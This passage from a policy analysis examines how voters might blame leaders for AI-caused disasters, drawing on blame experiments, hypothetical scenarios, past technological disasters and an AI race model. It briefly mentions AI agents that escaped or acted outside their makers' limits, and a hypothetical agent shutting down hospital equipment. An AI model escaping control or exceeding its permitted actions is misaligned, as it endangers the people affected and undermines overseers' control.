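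When the answer was wrong, people who had done the work themselves received an average reward of €0.85, compared with €1.30 for people who had delegated to the algorithm. Delegating to a person made almost no difference (€0.73 against €0.83). When the answer was right, people lost no credit for having delegated, whether to a person or the algorithm.

This suggests that delegating to a machine can deflect some blame, but the evidence is weak. The advantage was worth about 44 cents and was barely statistically significant. Feier and colleagues tested the effects of delegating to a machine and to a person separately, and a clear result for one but not the other does not prove that the two effects differ. The experiment also used a failed logic puzzle, which is very different from a disaster.

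*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) examines more serious harm, such as discrimination by an automated decision system. In three studies with 1,153 people, participants put a lot of blame on both the developers and the users of the system. Whether they also blamed the AI depended mostly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all, and those who did blame it blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans. People can therefore blame an AI system without blaming the humans any less.

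Neither experiment involved politicians. A leader whose own government uses an AI system to make decisions is in a similar position to the users in these studies, but a leader who only allowed a company to sell the system is less directly involved in the harm. Voters would need some other reason to hold that second leader responsible.

### A blackout caused by a foreign state

Three hypothetical disasters show how voters might assign blame. In the first, a foreign state uses an AI model from a company in the leader's country to black out a large region for a week.

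This case offers the leader the best chance of a rally, because there is a foreign enemy. A rally depends largely on how quickly the government can identify the attacker and convince the public. If ministers called the blackout an equipment failure and had to correct themselves days before an election, they could repeat the Spanish government's mistake. AI's role might come out even later, and perhaps only if the AI company disclosed it, as Anthropic did after the 2025 spying campaign.

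Voters could also blame the company for building a model that could do this, or for failing to notice who was using it. The company might answer that a rival's model would have worked just as well. Voters could blame local electricity companies and their regulators too. Confusion about who was responsible could protect the leader, as it seems to have protected the mayor of New Orleans in 1965.

Several earlier decisions could direct the blame back to the leader:

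- Security agencies had warned that this particular model could find weaknesses in the power grid, and the leader let the company release it anyway.
- The government had turned down a request for money to protect the grid.
- The leader had praised the model in public as a national achievement.

The third decision would give opponents the most memorable picture, the leader on stage with the company's chief executive, even though that decision would have done nothing to cause the blackout. A leader who has claimed credit for a company's success will struggle to appear unconnected to its failures. Opposition leaders would find the attack harder to make if they had also praised the model.

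### A pathogen made by one person

In the second case, someone working alone uses an AI model to help make a pathogen, and thousands of people die.

The attacker would deserve most of the blame but might be hard to blame. Investigators could take months to establish that someone had released the disease deliberately, and the attacker might be dead or still unknown. Until then, voters would see an outbreak and judge the government's handling of it. They could compare its record with those of other countries, as they could during COVID-19. IZA suggests that American voters may have punished Trump for responses that differed from those of other rich countries.

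Once people learned that AI had helped, the company would be in more trouble than in the blackout case. A foreign state has many skilled people and could perhaps have carried out the attack without the model. A lone attacker might not have been able to, so people could reasonably say that the attack would not have happened without the company's product.

How much voters blamed the leader would depend heavily on what the government had known. Suppose a government laboratory had tested the model, found that it gave dangerous help, and sent a report that nobody acted on. The leader would find that very hard to defend. If the government had never tested the model, the leader could say that nobody had known of the danger. Fear of blame could therefore make leaders less willing to order tests, since every bad result would create a record that the government had been warned.

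Verasight found that most Americans want independent review of the most powerful AI systems. A leader who had blocked it would have to explain why the government had chosen not to check those systems, which would weaken this defence. The defence would work better if nobody had ever asked the leader to require a review.

### An accident involving a company's AI agent

In the third case, a private hospital group has an AI agent reorganise its computer systems. Without anyone intending harm, the agent shuts down equipment it should have left alone, and patients die before staff can restore it.

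Voters are unlikely to rally around the leader when there is no enemy. Research by Lima and colleagues suggests that people would blame both the company that built the agent and the hospital group that used it. The government would be further from the harm than either, so the leader would have the best chance of escaping blame in this case. The leader could also respond quickly by ordering an investigation or promising to pay the victims, and evidence from storms suggests that voters reward visible action.

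If a government agency had been using the agent, though, voters would have a direct reason to blame the government, and any official who had been warned that the agent was unreliable would be in a difficult position. Blaming the machine might help a little, as it did in the experiment with logic puzzles, but people could still ask who had decided to trust it.

Even if an accident involved only private companies, the leader would find it hard to say that nobody could have seen it coming, because the escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed had already shown that agents can act outside the limits their makers set. If the leader had responded to those incidents by asking companies to police themselves, the companies would be an obvious target for blame, but opponents would say that the leader had trusted the wrong people. Feier and colleagues found that people did not judge someone more leniently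 for having delegated to another person, although they cite earlier experiments in which delegating did sometimes shift responsibility.

The size of the accident would matter too, as would any earlier accident like it. A few deaths at one hospital group might remain a scandal about two companies. If another agent caused similar deaths a year later, the first accident would be a specific warning, and voters would have good reason to ask what the government had done in response.

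## What past technological disasters did to leaders and policy

Technological disasters have changed policy more often than they have driven national leaders from office. In eight well-known cases, from Three Mile Island to the Colonial Pipeline cyberattack, governments nearly always tightened the rules or dropped the system that had failed. The leaders mostly stayed in office or lost it largely for other reasons. An AI disaster is less certain to bring stricter rules, because governments may fear falling behind a rival country.

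### The choice of cases

No country has yet had a high-profile AI disaster, so the best available evidence comes from failures that resemble one in some respect:

- **Nuclear accidents.** Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 involved a technology that governments had promoted and many people dreaded. Fukushima counts as two cases, because it affected politics in Germany as well as Japan.
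- **Government algorithms.** The Netherlands, Britain and Australia each used an automated system that harmed large numbers of people.
- **Cyberattacks.** The SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks were the kind of event that governments expect AI to make more common.

In each case it matters what the leader had said beforehand, what the failure cost the leader, and what policy changed.

Famous cases make political consequences look more common than they are, because people remember a disaster partly for those consequences. Suppose 100 serious accidents happen and ten of them lead to a resignation or a new law. If historians write about nine of those ten, but only nine of the other 90, a reader will find 18 accidents and conclude that half of all serious accidents have political consequences, when only 10% do.

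Governments can also keep an accident from becoming widely known. In 1957 a fire at the Windscale reactor in north-west England spread radioactive material across the country. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full inquiry report, which was not published until 1988. His party won the next election with a larger majority. The record of past disasters also excludes any that worried leaders prevented.

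### Fukushima and Angela Merkel

In autumn 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of Germany's nuclear reactors, undoing a 2001 plan to close them. Merkel later said in the German government's *Video-Podcast der Bundeskanzlerin #15/11* (2011) that she had always supported nuclear power.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. Within days German Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended for three months the extension of reactor lifetimes and ordered the country's seven oldest reactors to shut down. By June her government had decided to close every German reactor by the end of 2022.

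In *Der Weg zur Energie der Zukunft*, a speech to parliament, Merkel (2011) gave a reason unrelated to votes for turning against nuclear power. She had accepted its small remaining risk because she was convinced that a serious accident would not happen in a technologically advanced country with high safety standards, but one then happened in Japan. She said that although nobody expected a similar tsunami in Germany, the accident had shown that governments could not rely on the estimates behind their decisions.

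This is a reasonable argument, but German reactors were no more dangerous in June than they had been in the autumn. The government's own ethics commission, quoted in Renn's *Wissen und Moral* (2011), said the accident had changed how people perceived the risk but not the risk itself. According to PRI (2011), Merkel's economy minister, Rainer Brüderle, told a private meeting of business leaders that the three-month suspension was a political ploy, and the minutes leaked to a newspaper.

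The leak came at a bad time for Merkel's Christian Democrats (CDU), who had governed the state of Baden-Württemberg for 58 years and faced an election there on 27 March. The state's premier, Stefan Mappus, had been one of the most prominent supporters of keeping the reactors open. The CDU was allied with the Free Democrats (FDP) against the Greens and the Social Democrats (SPD). In *Green governments*, Potrafke and Wüthrich (2020) collected polls from before and after the accident.

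| Date | CDU and FDP | Greens and SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Poll, 10–12 March | 48% | 43% |
| Poll, 14–17 March | 44.5% | 46% |
| Election, 27 March | 44.3% | 47.3% |

Baden-Württemberg's governing coalition went from a five-point lead to a three-point defeat in just over two weeks, and Germany got its first Green state premier. Merkel said the debate over Fukushima had clearly caused the defeat.

The accident probably decided the election, but only because the race was already close. The Greens and the SPD had been ahead in January, after violent protests over a plan to rebuild Stuttgart's main railway station, and Mappus was also unpopular for other reasons. Potrafke and Wüthrich found that Fukushima hardly changed the results of other German state elections in 2011. In Rhineland-Palatinate, which voted on the same day, the Greens gained 10.8 points, but Merkel's CDU gained too, according to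 DW's *Green victory* (2011). The SPD, which governed that state and had long opposed nuclear power, lost almost ten points.

Merkel herself suffered little political damage. The defeat weakened her coalition in the upper house of parliament, where the states vote, but the Associated Press (2011) reported that she planned no change to her cabinet. She won the next national election, in 2013, with 41.5% of the vote, and stayed in office until 2021.

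Her change of policy may have helped. *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions* (Meyer and Schoen, 2015) used surveys from before and after the accident to estimate what would have happened if she had kept supporting nuclear power. Respondents rated nuclear power from −5 (close all reactors at once) to +5 (build more). Among people who identified with the CDU or its Bavarian sister party, the average fell from 1.46 in mid-2010 to −1.34 just after the accident, the largest drop among any party's supporters. If the government had not changed its position, its most loyal voters would have been much closer to the opposition on this issue.

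Meyer and Schoen then estimated how much that distance affected people's votes. They calculated that without the reversal, the CDU would have lost 9 to 14% of its core supporters, or one to two points of the national vote. Their figures may imply a slightly larger loss, since core supporters made up about a fifth of the people surveyed, and 9 to 14% of a fifth is about two to three points.

The reversal won over almost nobody else. In May 2011, 72% of Germans thought it was not credible, including nearly nine in ten opposition supporters, while 60% of the CDU's own supporters found it credible. Merkel benefited by keeping votes, as Weaver's account of blame avoidance would predict. Meyer and Schoen could not tell whether she acted from calculation or conviction. An election was two weeks away at the time, which gave her reason to reverse course whether or not she was convinced.

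The national policy change lasted. Germany's last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late. The new Green-led government of Baden-Württemberg changed less than its voters had hoped. Potrafke and Wüthrich compared the state with a weighted mix of other German states that had followed a similar path until 2010. They found no effect of Green leadership on carbon emissions or total renewable energy use by 2015, and the share of wind power had fallen behind that of the comparison group.

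### Fukushima and Naoto Kan

Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan, had also inherited a pro-nuclear policy and kept it. The national energy plan called for building 14 new reactors and raising nuclear power's share of generating capacity from 29% to 53% by 2030.

Kan's government was already unpopular before the disaster, with 19.9% approval in a poll by the news agency Kyodo (Associated Press, *Japan PM's Approval Rating Sinks To New Low*). Afterwards its approval rose to 28.3%, a small rally effect. CTV News reported that 58% approved of how the government was handling the earthquake and tsunami, while about as many criticised its handling of the nuclear plant, so people judged the two responses separately. By August, approval had fallen to 15.8%.

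Kan resigned at the end of that month. Kingston (2011) argues in *Ousting Kan Naoto* that Kan fell largely because he tried to change nuclear policy. In May he asked a power company to close the Hamaoka plant, which stood on a major fault line. He dropped the plan for new reactors, called for a regulator independent of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and proposed a law to support renewable energy. Power companies, business federations and the opposition Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) pushed hard for him to resign. He survived a no-confidence motion in June only by implying that he would step down, then refused to leave until parliament passed the renewable-energy law.

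Power companies had money and information to use against Kan. Current and former executives of TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima plant, and eight other power companies gave 72.5% of individual donations to the LDP's fundraising body in 2009. TEPCO twice spread false stories that Kan had made the accident worse, and later had to withdraw them. In one, it claimed that his visit to the plant had delayed the release of pressure from the reactors.

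Kingston plainly sympathises with Kan's energy policy, and wrote within weeks of the resignation. Kan also had rivals in his own party, faced an opposition-controlled upper house, and habitually announced decisions without consulting colleagues. He might have lost office that year even without the nuclear accident.

Kan gained little support from a popular policy. In July, 77% of Japanese people wanted to phase out nuclear power gradually, but only 15% of them supported his cabinet, the same share as among the public overall. A leader who tightens the rules after a disaster can therefore lose an industry's support without gaining any from voters.

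Voters also did not punish the party that bore more of the responsibility, the LDP. It had governed for most of the years when Japan built its reactors and regulated them laxly. In 2001 TEPCO told the regulator that a tsunami at Fukushima could reach 5.7 metres at most, and the regulator never asked for evidence. The wave in 2011 was more than twice as high. Yet in December 2012 the LDP, still the more pro-nuclear of the two main parties, won 294 seats, while Kan's party fell from 308 seats at the previous election to 57. A rise in sales tax and years of party infighting contributed heavily to that result, but the LDP's record on nuclear safety did not stop it from winning.

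Japan changed its nuclear policy after the Fukushima disaster, then partly reversed the changes. It created an independent nuclear regulator in 2012 and shut down all its reactors for a time. The Liberal Democratic Party dropped plans for a complete phase-out, and reactors that met the stricter safety standards began to restart in 2015.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case is closer to AI, because a self-learning algorithm played a known part and the government was the one using it.

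Parents in the Netherlands could claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. If the tax authority found a mistake, such as a missing signature, it could treat the whole claim as invalid and demand a full year's money back. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 an algorithm gave applications a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and officials investigated those with the highest scores. The authorities later estimated that they had wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud. Some lost their homes or their marriages.

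Prime Minister Mark Rutte had promoted the policy behind the algorithm, though not the algorithm itself. After news in 2013 that criminal gangs had used Bulgarians to claim Dutch benefits, parliament demanded tougher enforcement, and Rutte chaired a committee of ministers on fighting fraud.

*Unprecedented Injustice*, the report of a Dutch parliamentary inquiry, came out in December 2020, and the whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. The resignation, the largest of any case here, overstates the political damage. The country was due to vote in March anyway, and Rutte stayed on as caretaker until then. His party, the VVD, came first again and rose from 33 seats to 34. The four governing parties together rose from 76 seats to 78, and by January 2022 they had formed another government under Rutte.

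Several things protected him. The election took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many voters preferred a familiar leader. Many parties also shared responsibility. The Labour Party was in opposition by 2021, but it had been in government when much of the harm occurred, and its leader, a former social affairs minister, resigned the day before the cabinet did. Most parties had once called for a tougher line on fraud. The 26,000 parents whom the state had treated badly were also a tiny part of an electorate of 13 million.

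The two members of parliament who did the most to uncover the scandal, Pieter Omtzigt of the Christian Democrats and Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party, gained little for their parties. Omtzigt received a huge personal vote, but his party lost four seats and Leijten's lost five. Rutte came closer to losing his job in April 2021, when notes from the coalition talks showed that he had discussed moving Omtzigt to another post, which he had denied to reporters. The Spanish government in 2004 was also endangered more by an apparent lie than by the original failure.

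Policy changed, but not only in response to AI. The government promised each wronged family at least €30,000. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality data. A public register of government algorithms opened in December 2022, and the data protection authority set up a unit to supervise algorithms in 2023. The algorithm had mainly affected which families officials chose to investigate. The demand for full repayment came from officials' harsh reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court had upheld until 2019.

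### Five shorter cases

| Case | What the leader had said | Cost to the leader | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Jimmy Carter had called nuclear power a last resort in his 1976 campaign | Lost in 1980, after high inflation and the Iran hostage crisis | Stricter operator training and emergency planning |
| England's exam grades, 2020 | Boris Johnson called the results "robust" | Embarrassment and a reversal within days; Johnson kept his job until 2022 | Teachers' grades replaced the algorithm's |
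| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | Scott Morrison, then the minister for welfare, promised to police it strictly | As prime minister, won in 2019 and lost in 2022 | Refunds, compensation and a royal commission |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Donald Trump played the attack down once it was public | Impossible to measure, since he had already lost the election | New security standards for software that federal agencies buy |
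| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Joe Biden had just taken office | Approval stayed above 50% | First mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipelines |

Orders for new American reactors were already declining before the accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for ending the growth of nuclear power in the United States. Power companies had ordered few reactors since the mid-1970s because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. The accident then made new plants even slower and more expensive to build.

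The two algorithms in the table were far simpler than modern AI. When England cancelled its school-leaving exams because of COVID-19, the exam regulator graded pupils using a formula based largely on each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils. The formula lowered about 39% of the grades teachers had proposed. A brilliant pupil at a school where pupils had rarely earned top grades could lose a university place.

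Robodebt used even simpler arithmetic. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, seemed to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those with no income. The system then sent a demand for repayment. The government eventually agreed to refund more than A$700 million.

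The British government backed down in four days, while the Australian government took more than three years, even though Robodebt harmed more people, and more seriously. A likely reason is that hundreds of thousands of English families got their exam results on the same morning, knew that an algorithm had produced them, and could compare them. Robodebt's victims received letters one at a time, and many assumed they had made a mistake themselves.

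Johnson also tried to blame the software, telling pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The head of the exam regulator resigned, and Johnson removed the most senior civil servant in the education department, but the education secretary stayed in office for another year.

The cyberattacks did even less political damage. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to widely used software. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the spies then broke into nine American federal agencies and about 100 companies. It was one of the most serious intrusions ever discovered, but nothing stopped working, so most people had no reason to notice it.

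The Colonial Pipeline attack was much more visible. In May 2021 criminals locked the business computers of the company, which carried nearly half the fuel used on America's east coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days, drivers queued for petrol, and thousands of filling stations ran dry. Americans could easily have blamed the government for leaving pipeline security to voluntary guidelines. But the shortage was over in about two weeks, the attack didn't cause many deaths, and the next national election was 18 months away. Regulators still replaced the voluntary guidelines with mandatory rules before the end of May.

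These two attacks suggest that an AI-enabled cyberattack would have to last longer, or kill people, before it threatened a leader politically. They also suggest that governments can tighten regulation even when voters punish no one. Officials may act because an attack exposed a weakness or because they fear the next one will be worse.

### When a disaster changes the law

A *focusing event* is a sudden, harmful and visible event that moves a problem up the political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the idea in *After Disaster* (1997). The public and policymakers learn of such an event at almost the same time, so officials cannot quietly deal with it first. Unlike Robodebt, England's exam results fit this description well. Meyer and Schoen add that heavy coverage makes people angry and anxious, which can lead them to question long-held views.

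Attention alone rarely produces a law. Birkland's work and John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) point to further conditions:

- People come to see the event as a failure of policy, rather than as bad luck.
- An organised group keeps pressing for change after the news has moved on.
- Someone already has a workable proposal.
- The proposal's opponents are too weak, or too embarrassed, to block it.

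The American drug law of 1962 met all these conditions. Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Very few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had repeatedly refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mostly over high prices. By the summer of 1962, a Senate committee had removed many of the important provisions from his bill, with help from President John F. Kennedy's administration. On 15 July, the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The press had already published photographs of children harmed by the drug, and readers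 now learned how close the United States had come to the same disaster. Kennedy asked for a stronger law, and Congress passed one unanimously in October.

The law's main change was to make companies prove that a drug works before they sell it. That would not have prevented the harm from thalidomide, which was an effective sedative but unsafe. An earlier law had already given Kelsey the power to reject unsafe drugs. Kefauver's requirement became law because it was ready when the public wanted action. The content of an AI law passed after a disaster could likewise depend more on which bills had already been written than on what had gone wrong.

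Thalidomide is also evidence that a near miss can be enough to change policy. Most of the harm happened abroad, and the American system had largely worked. But the victims were babies, the cause was beyond doubt, and no politician wanted to oppose the story's heroine. An AI system that broke out of a test and did no lasting damage would lack most of these features.

### The case for expecting a crackdown

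Many people who want a thriving AI industry argue that an unprepared government would overreact to a disaster. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) explains how this could happen. A government with no staff to test models and no agreed standard for what is too dangerous can only ban a model or accept the risk. Intelligence agencies and the military would probably take over because they already have expertise, and they tend to prefer secrecy and central control. They would base their decisions on whatever evidence was available that week.

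Leicht and Phillips-Robins saw a first sign of this in June 2026, when the American government abruptly banned access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and lifted the restrictions weeks later. One senior official had suggested requiring companies to prove their models safe before release, as drug makers must. After an AI disaster, such a proposal could pass as quickly as Kefauver's did.

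They expect the danger of overreaction to be greatest with open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have copied. If officials cannot tell a safe open model from a dangerous one, they may try to block them all.

Arbitrary rules could also make the country less safe. If a company finds that its next model can help people make biological weapons, and expects a ban if it reports this, its executives may keep quiet. The government would then lose the time it needed to prepare vaccines and protective equipment.

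McGuire similarly argues in *The Coming AI Backlash* that the longer Washington puts off regulation, the more public pressure builds and the more likely Congress is to act in haste after a crisis. The resulting laws could harm American competitiveness and still fail to protect people.

A leader who favours the industry therefore has a reason to regulate it modestly now. A disaster would lose the leader votes through blame (*L* in the earlier formula) and also put at risk the investment, donations and prestige that the leader gets from promoting AI.

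German nuclear power is the best historical evidence that an accident abroad can hurt a domestic industry. In autumn 2010 the industry won permission to run its reactors for longer, but it lost that permission within months because of the Fukushima accident in Japan, which it had no power to prevent. A disaster involving a Chinese model could hurt American AI companies in the same way.

The other cases are weaker examples of overreaction. The new pipeline rules were not a ban, the American nuclear industry kept running its existing plants after Three Mile Island, and Japan restarted reactors it had shut down after Fukushima. Overreaction seems most likely when most of the public already dislikes the technology and can manage without it. Many Americans dislike AI, but if a country's growth depends on AI, giving it up would be far harder than giving up nuclear power was for Germany.

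The incentive is also flawed. A crackdown after a disaster would hurt the whole industry for years, while a president may have only two years left in office. Each company would also rather leave the precautions to its rivals. McGuire and Leicht may be right about what is good for the industry, but that may not be enough to sway its donors or the politicians they support.

### The case that a race would continue

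Germany could close its reactors without giving a rival a decisive advantage, and the United States was not competing with the Soviet Union over sedatives. AI may be different. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that a limited disaster would leave two competing countries under just as much pressure to race as before.

In the model, two countries are trying to be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can. Five quantities matter:

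- *V* is the value of the technology if it works safely.
- *π* is the probability that it does.
- *D* is the damage that each country suffers if it does not.
- *I* is the cost of deploying it.
- *S* is the share of the benefits that goes to the country that comes second.

The country that deploys first can expect

(1 − *S*) × *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D* − *I*.

The country that comes second can expect

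*S* × *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D*.

The expected damage, (1 − *π*) × *D*, is the same in both lines. A catastrophe would hit both countries equally, whichever of them had caused it. When a leader subtracts one line from the other to see whether it is better to go first, the damage cancels out and leaves

(1 − 2*S*) × *π* × *V* − *I*.

If this is positive, going first is better than coming second, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Tan calls the result the cancellation effect.

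These invented figures show how it works. The technology is worth 40 and costs 10 to deploy. In the first row, the technology has an 80% chance of being safe, a catastrophe costs each country 200, and the winner takes everything.

| Situation | Goes first | Comes second | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −18 | −40 | 22 |
| Leaders now think a catastrophe would cost 400 | −58 | −80 | 22 |
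| Leaders now think the chance of safety is 40% | −114 | −120 | 6 |
| The country in second place gets 40% of the benefits | −30.8 | −27.2 | −3.6 |
| Only the country that deploys pays an extra 150 if things go wrong | −48 | −40 | −8 |

At the starting point, both countries expect to lose, and both would be better off if neither deployed the technology. But each would rather lose 18 than 40, so they race. If a limited disaster convinces leaders that a full catastrophe would be twice as bad, both outcomes get worse, but the advantage of going first stays at 22 (second row). Tan therefore expects such a disaster, on its own, to change little.

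A disaster could speed up the AI race. If each government believes that its safety work is better than its rival's, a greater fear of catastrophe gives it a stronger reason to build advanced AI first. After an accident in China, American leaders might say that only the United States can be trusted with the technology, and Chinese leaders could say the same about China after an American accident.

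The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that harm falls equally on both countries. That assumption is plausible for a catastrophe that destroys civilisation, but much less plausible for a limited disaster such as a power cut to hospitals, which is one of Tan's own examples. The deaths from a power cut would occur in only one of the two countries.

Blame falls even less evenly than physical harm. If an American company's model causes a disaster, American voters may punish their president, but they cannot vote against the leader of China. A loss that only one side bears does not cancel out, as the last row of the table shows. Tan uses this point to argue that companies should have to deposit money and forfeit it if they deploy an uncertified system. Fear of losing office could have a similar effect on a president, although Tan does not consider it. That effect would be weaker if voters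 were just as ready to punish a president for letting China win.

Tan considers what happens when leaders raise their estimate of the damage, but a real accident might also convince them that the technology is less likely to be safe. In the third row of the example, this lower chance of safety cuts the advantage of going first from 22 to 6. If the chance fell below 25%, the advantage would disappear and leaders would have a selfish reason to wait.

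The model also assumes that the winner gets almost all the benefits. If the country in second place could still expect a large share, the pressure to race would disappear, as in the fourth row. Nobody knows whether AI will give one country such a complete advantage, but leaders' beliefs about this may matter more than the truth.

Finally, the model assumes the race is already under way and compares only going first with coming second, so it leaves out an agreement that neither side will deploy. Tan discusses an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which countries choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the expected harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. A limited disaster that raised leaders' estimate of that harm could therefore make an agreement possible, provided each side could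 check that the other was keeping it.

The argument about a crackdown and the argument about a race partly concern different decisions. After a disaster, a government could restrict which AI models the public may use, or make hospitals and power companies meet stricter standards, without slowing its most advanced research. The United States tightened its rules for civilian reactors after Three Mile Island and went on building nuclear weapons. Leaders who feared both angry voters and a foreign rival would have good reason to treat AI the same way. They could put visible limits on the products people feared and let the work they believed would decide the race continue, perhaps in greater secrecy.

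## Why preventing a disaster earns little credit

American voters have rewarded presidents for helping disaster victims but not for preparing for disasters. Voters probably don't dislike prevention, since most people approve when researchers tell them what a politician has done to prevent disasters. But voters usually see little of prevention, so a leader usually takes all the political damage from it and gets little credit in return.

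Preventing a disaster can even make the warning look like a false alarm. *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives the example of 1980s warnings that damage to the ozone layer would cause more skin cancer. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible. A critic has since cited the warnings as an exaggeration because the predicted disaster never happened. A government that prevented an AI disaster could face the same criticism, as well as complaints from the companies it had slowed down.

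### Relief wins votes but preparedness does not

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They used federal records to work out how much the government spent on disasters in each of about 3,100 counties in the three years before each election. Some of the money went to relief after disasters, such as compensating farmers for ruined crops. The rest went to preparedness, such as flood defences, firefighter training and earthquake planning.

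They then compared each county with itself at other elections to test whether the president's party did better there than usual when the county had received more relief than usual. They allowed for the national result, the amount of damage and the party's previous share of the county's vote.

When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. For the same rise in preparedness spending, the best estimate is a loss of about 0.2 points, and the margin of error allows a gain of only about 0.1.

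From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Counties that had received more preparedness money later suffered less damage. Healy and Malhotra estimated from this difference that a dollar of preparedness saved about $7.37 within one four-year election cycle. They valued the savings in each later cycle at about a third less than in the one before, because defences wear out and the government could have invested the money elsewhere. They estimated that the dollar saved about $15 over all future cycles.

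The $15 figure is imprecise. The margin of error around $7.37 runs from roughly $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average for the projects the government chose to fund. If officials chose the most urgent ones, the next dollar would save less. But even the low end of the range would be a good investment.

Healy and Malhotra tested several reasons why voters might ignore preparedness:

| Possible reason | Test | Result |
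|---|---|---|
| The benefits arrive after the president has left | Count only projects started and finished within one term | Still no reward |
| Voters remember only recent spending | Count only the year before the election | Relief won about as many votes as before, and preparedness still won none |
| Small projects go unnoticed | Look for a reward for the largest projects | None found |
| Voters prefer money paid to them personally | Separate payments to individuals from spending on whole communities | Only relief paid to individuals won votes |

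The result about personal payments matters most for AI, because a safety rule for frontier models pays nobody directly. Voters gave no more credit for community relief, such as money for clearing debris, than for flood defences, so a safety rule might earn few votes even if it worked well. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test whether it made a difference.

### When voters hear about prevention

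Voters may have ignored preparedness because they didn't want it or because they had never heard about it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). In the survey, 69% said the government should put prevention first, and 20% said relief. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

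The survey then described a state governor seeking re-election. Each person rated four versions of the governor: one who had increased spending on prevention, one who had declined to, one who had increased spending on relief, and one who had declined to. The governors who spent more had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Even so, spending more on prevention raised people's willingness to vote for the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief did. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

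Respondents knew almost nothing else about this governor, and a real opponent would talk about the tax rise, so the gain in a real election would be much smaller. But the experiment suggests that voters in the elections Healy and Malhotra studied were mostly uninformed rather than opposed to prevention.

Telling people what prevention achieves can make them want more of it, though the effect is modest. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. People who received no extra information gave preparedness about $44 million on average. Those who first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave it about $50 million. Having lived through a disaster made no consistent difference.

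Bechtel and Mannino sought to explain why the public is reluctant to prepare for disasters. In their survey, more than 30% of respondents opposed or were indifferent to a dam that would cost $2 million and save about $20 million in a flood. Gilens and colleagues saw the same survey as evidence of support for preparedness, since it made up only about 6% of federal spending on disaster preparedness and relief in Healy and Malhotra's data. Both readings are fair, because most Americans want much more prevention than they get, but a large minority does not support it even when it would save far more than it costs.

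Real votes provide some evidence too. Gilens and colleagues found 11 referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which state legislatures asked voters to approve a measure solely about preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all referendums that state legislatures put to voters over a similar period. These votes have the same weakness as the local votes on data centres, because nobody had to give up a preferred candidate to support prevention.

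Project Impact, a federal programme, comes closer to testing whether voters give credit for prevention. In the late 1990s it gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and community leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000 the change in the Democrats' share of the presidential vote was 1.9 points more favourable to them in the counties with these communities than elsewhere. Officials did not choose the communities at random, so something else could explain the difference, but perhaps voters do reward prevention they can see happening near them.

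Short has told officials they should feel "emboldened" to spend more on prevention, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). But Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. Officials who believe this have little reason to publicise their prevention work, so voters never hear about it and give them no credit, which seems to confirm the officials' belief.

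The advice would be harder to follow with AI. A governor who builds a flood wall can talk about floods without embarrassment, but a leader who claims credit for preventing an AI disaster has to remind voters that the government is promoting a technology that could cause one.

### How long a disaster keeps people interested

By January 2005, experts were calling the flood defences in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but the state took no large-scale action until after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of Californian voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. The measure won 67% of the vote in Los Angeles County, though most of the work would not protect that county.

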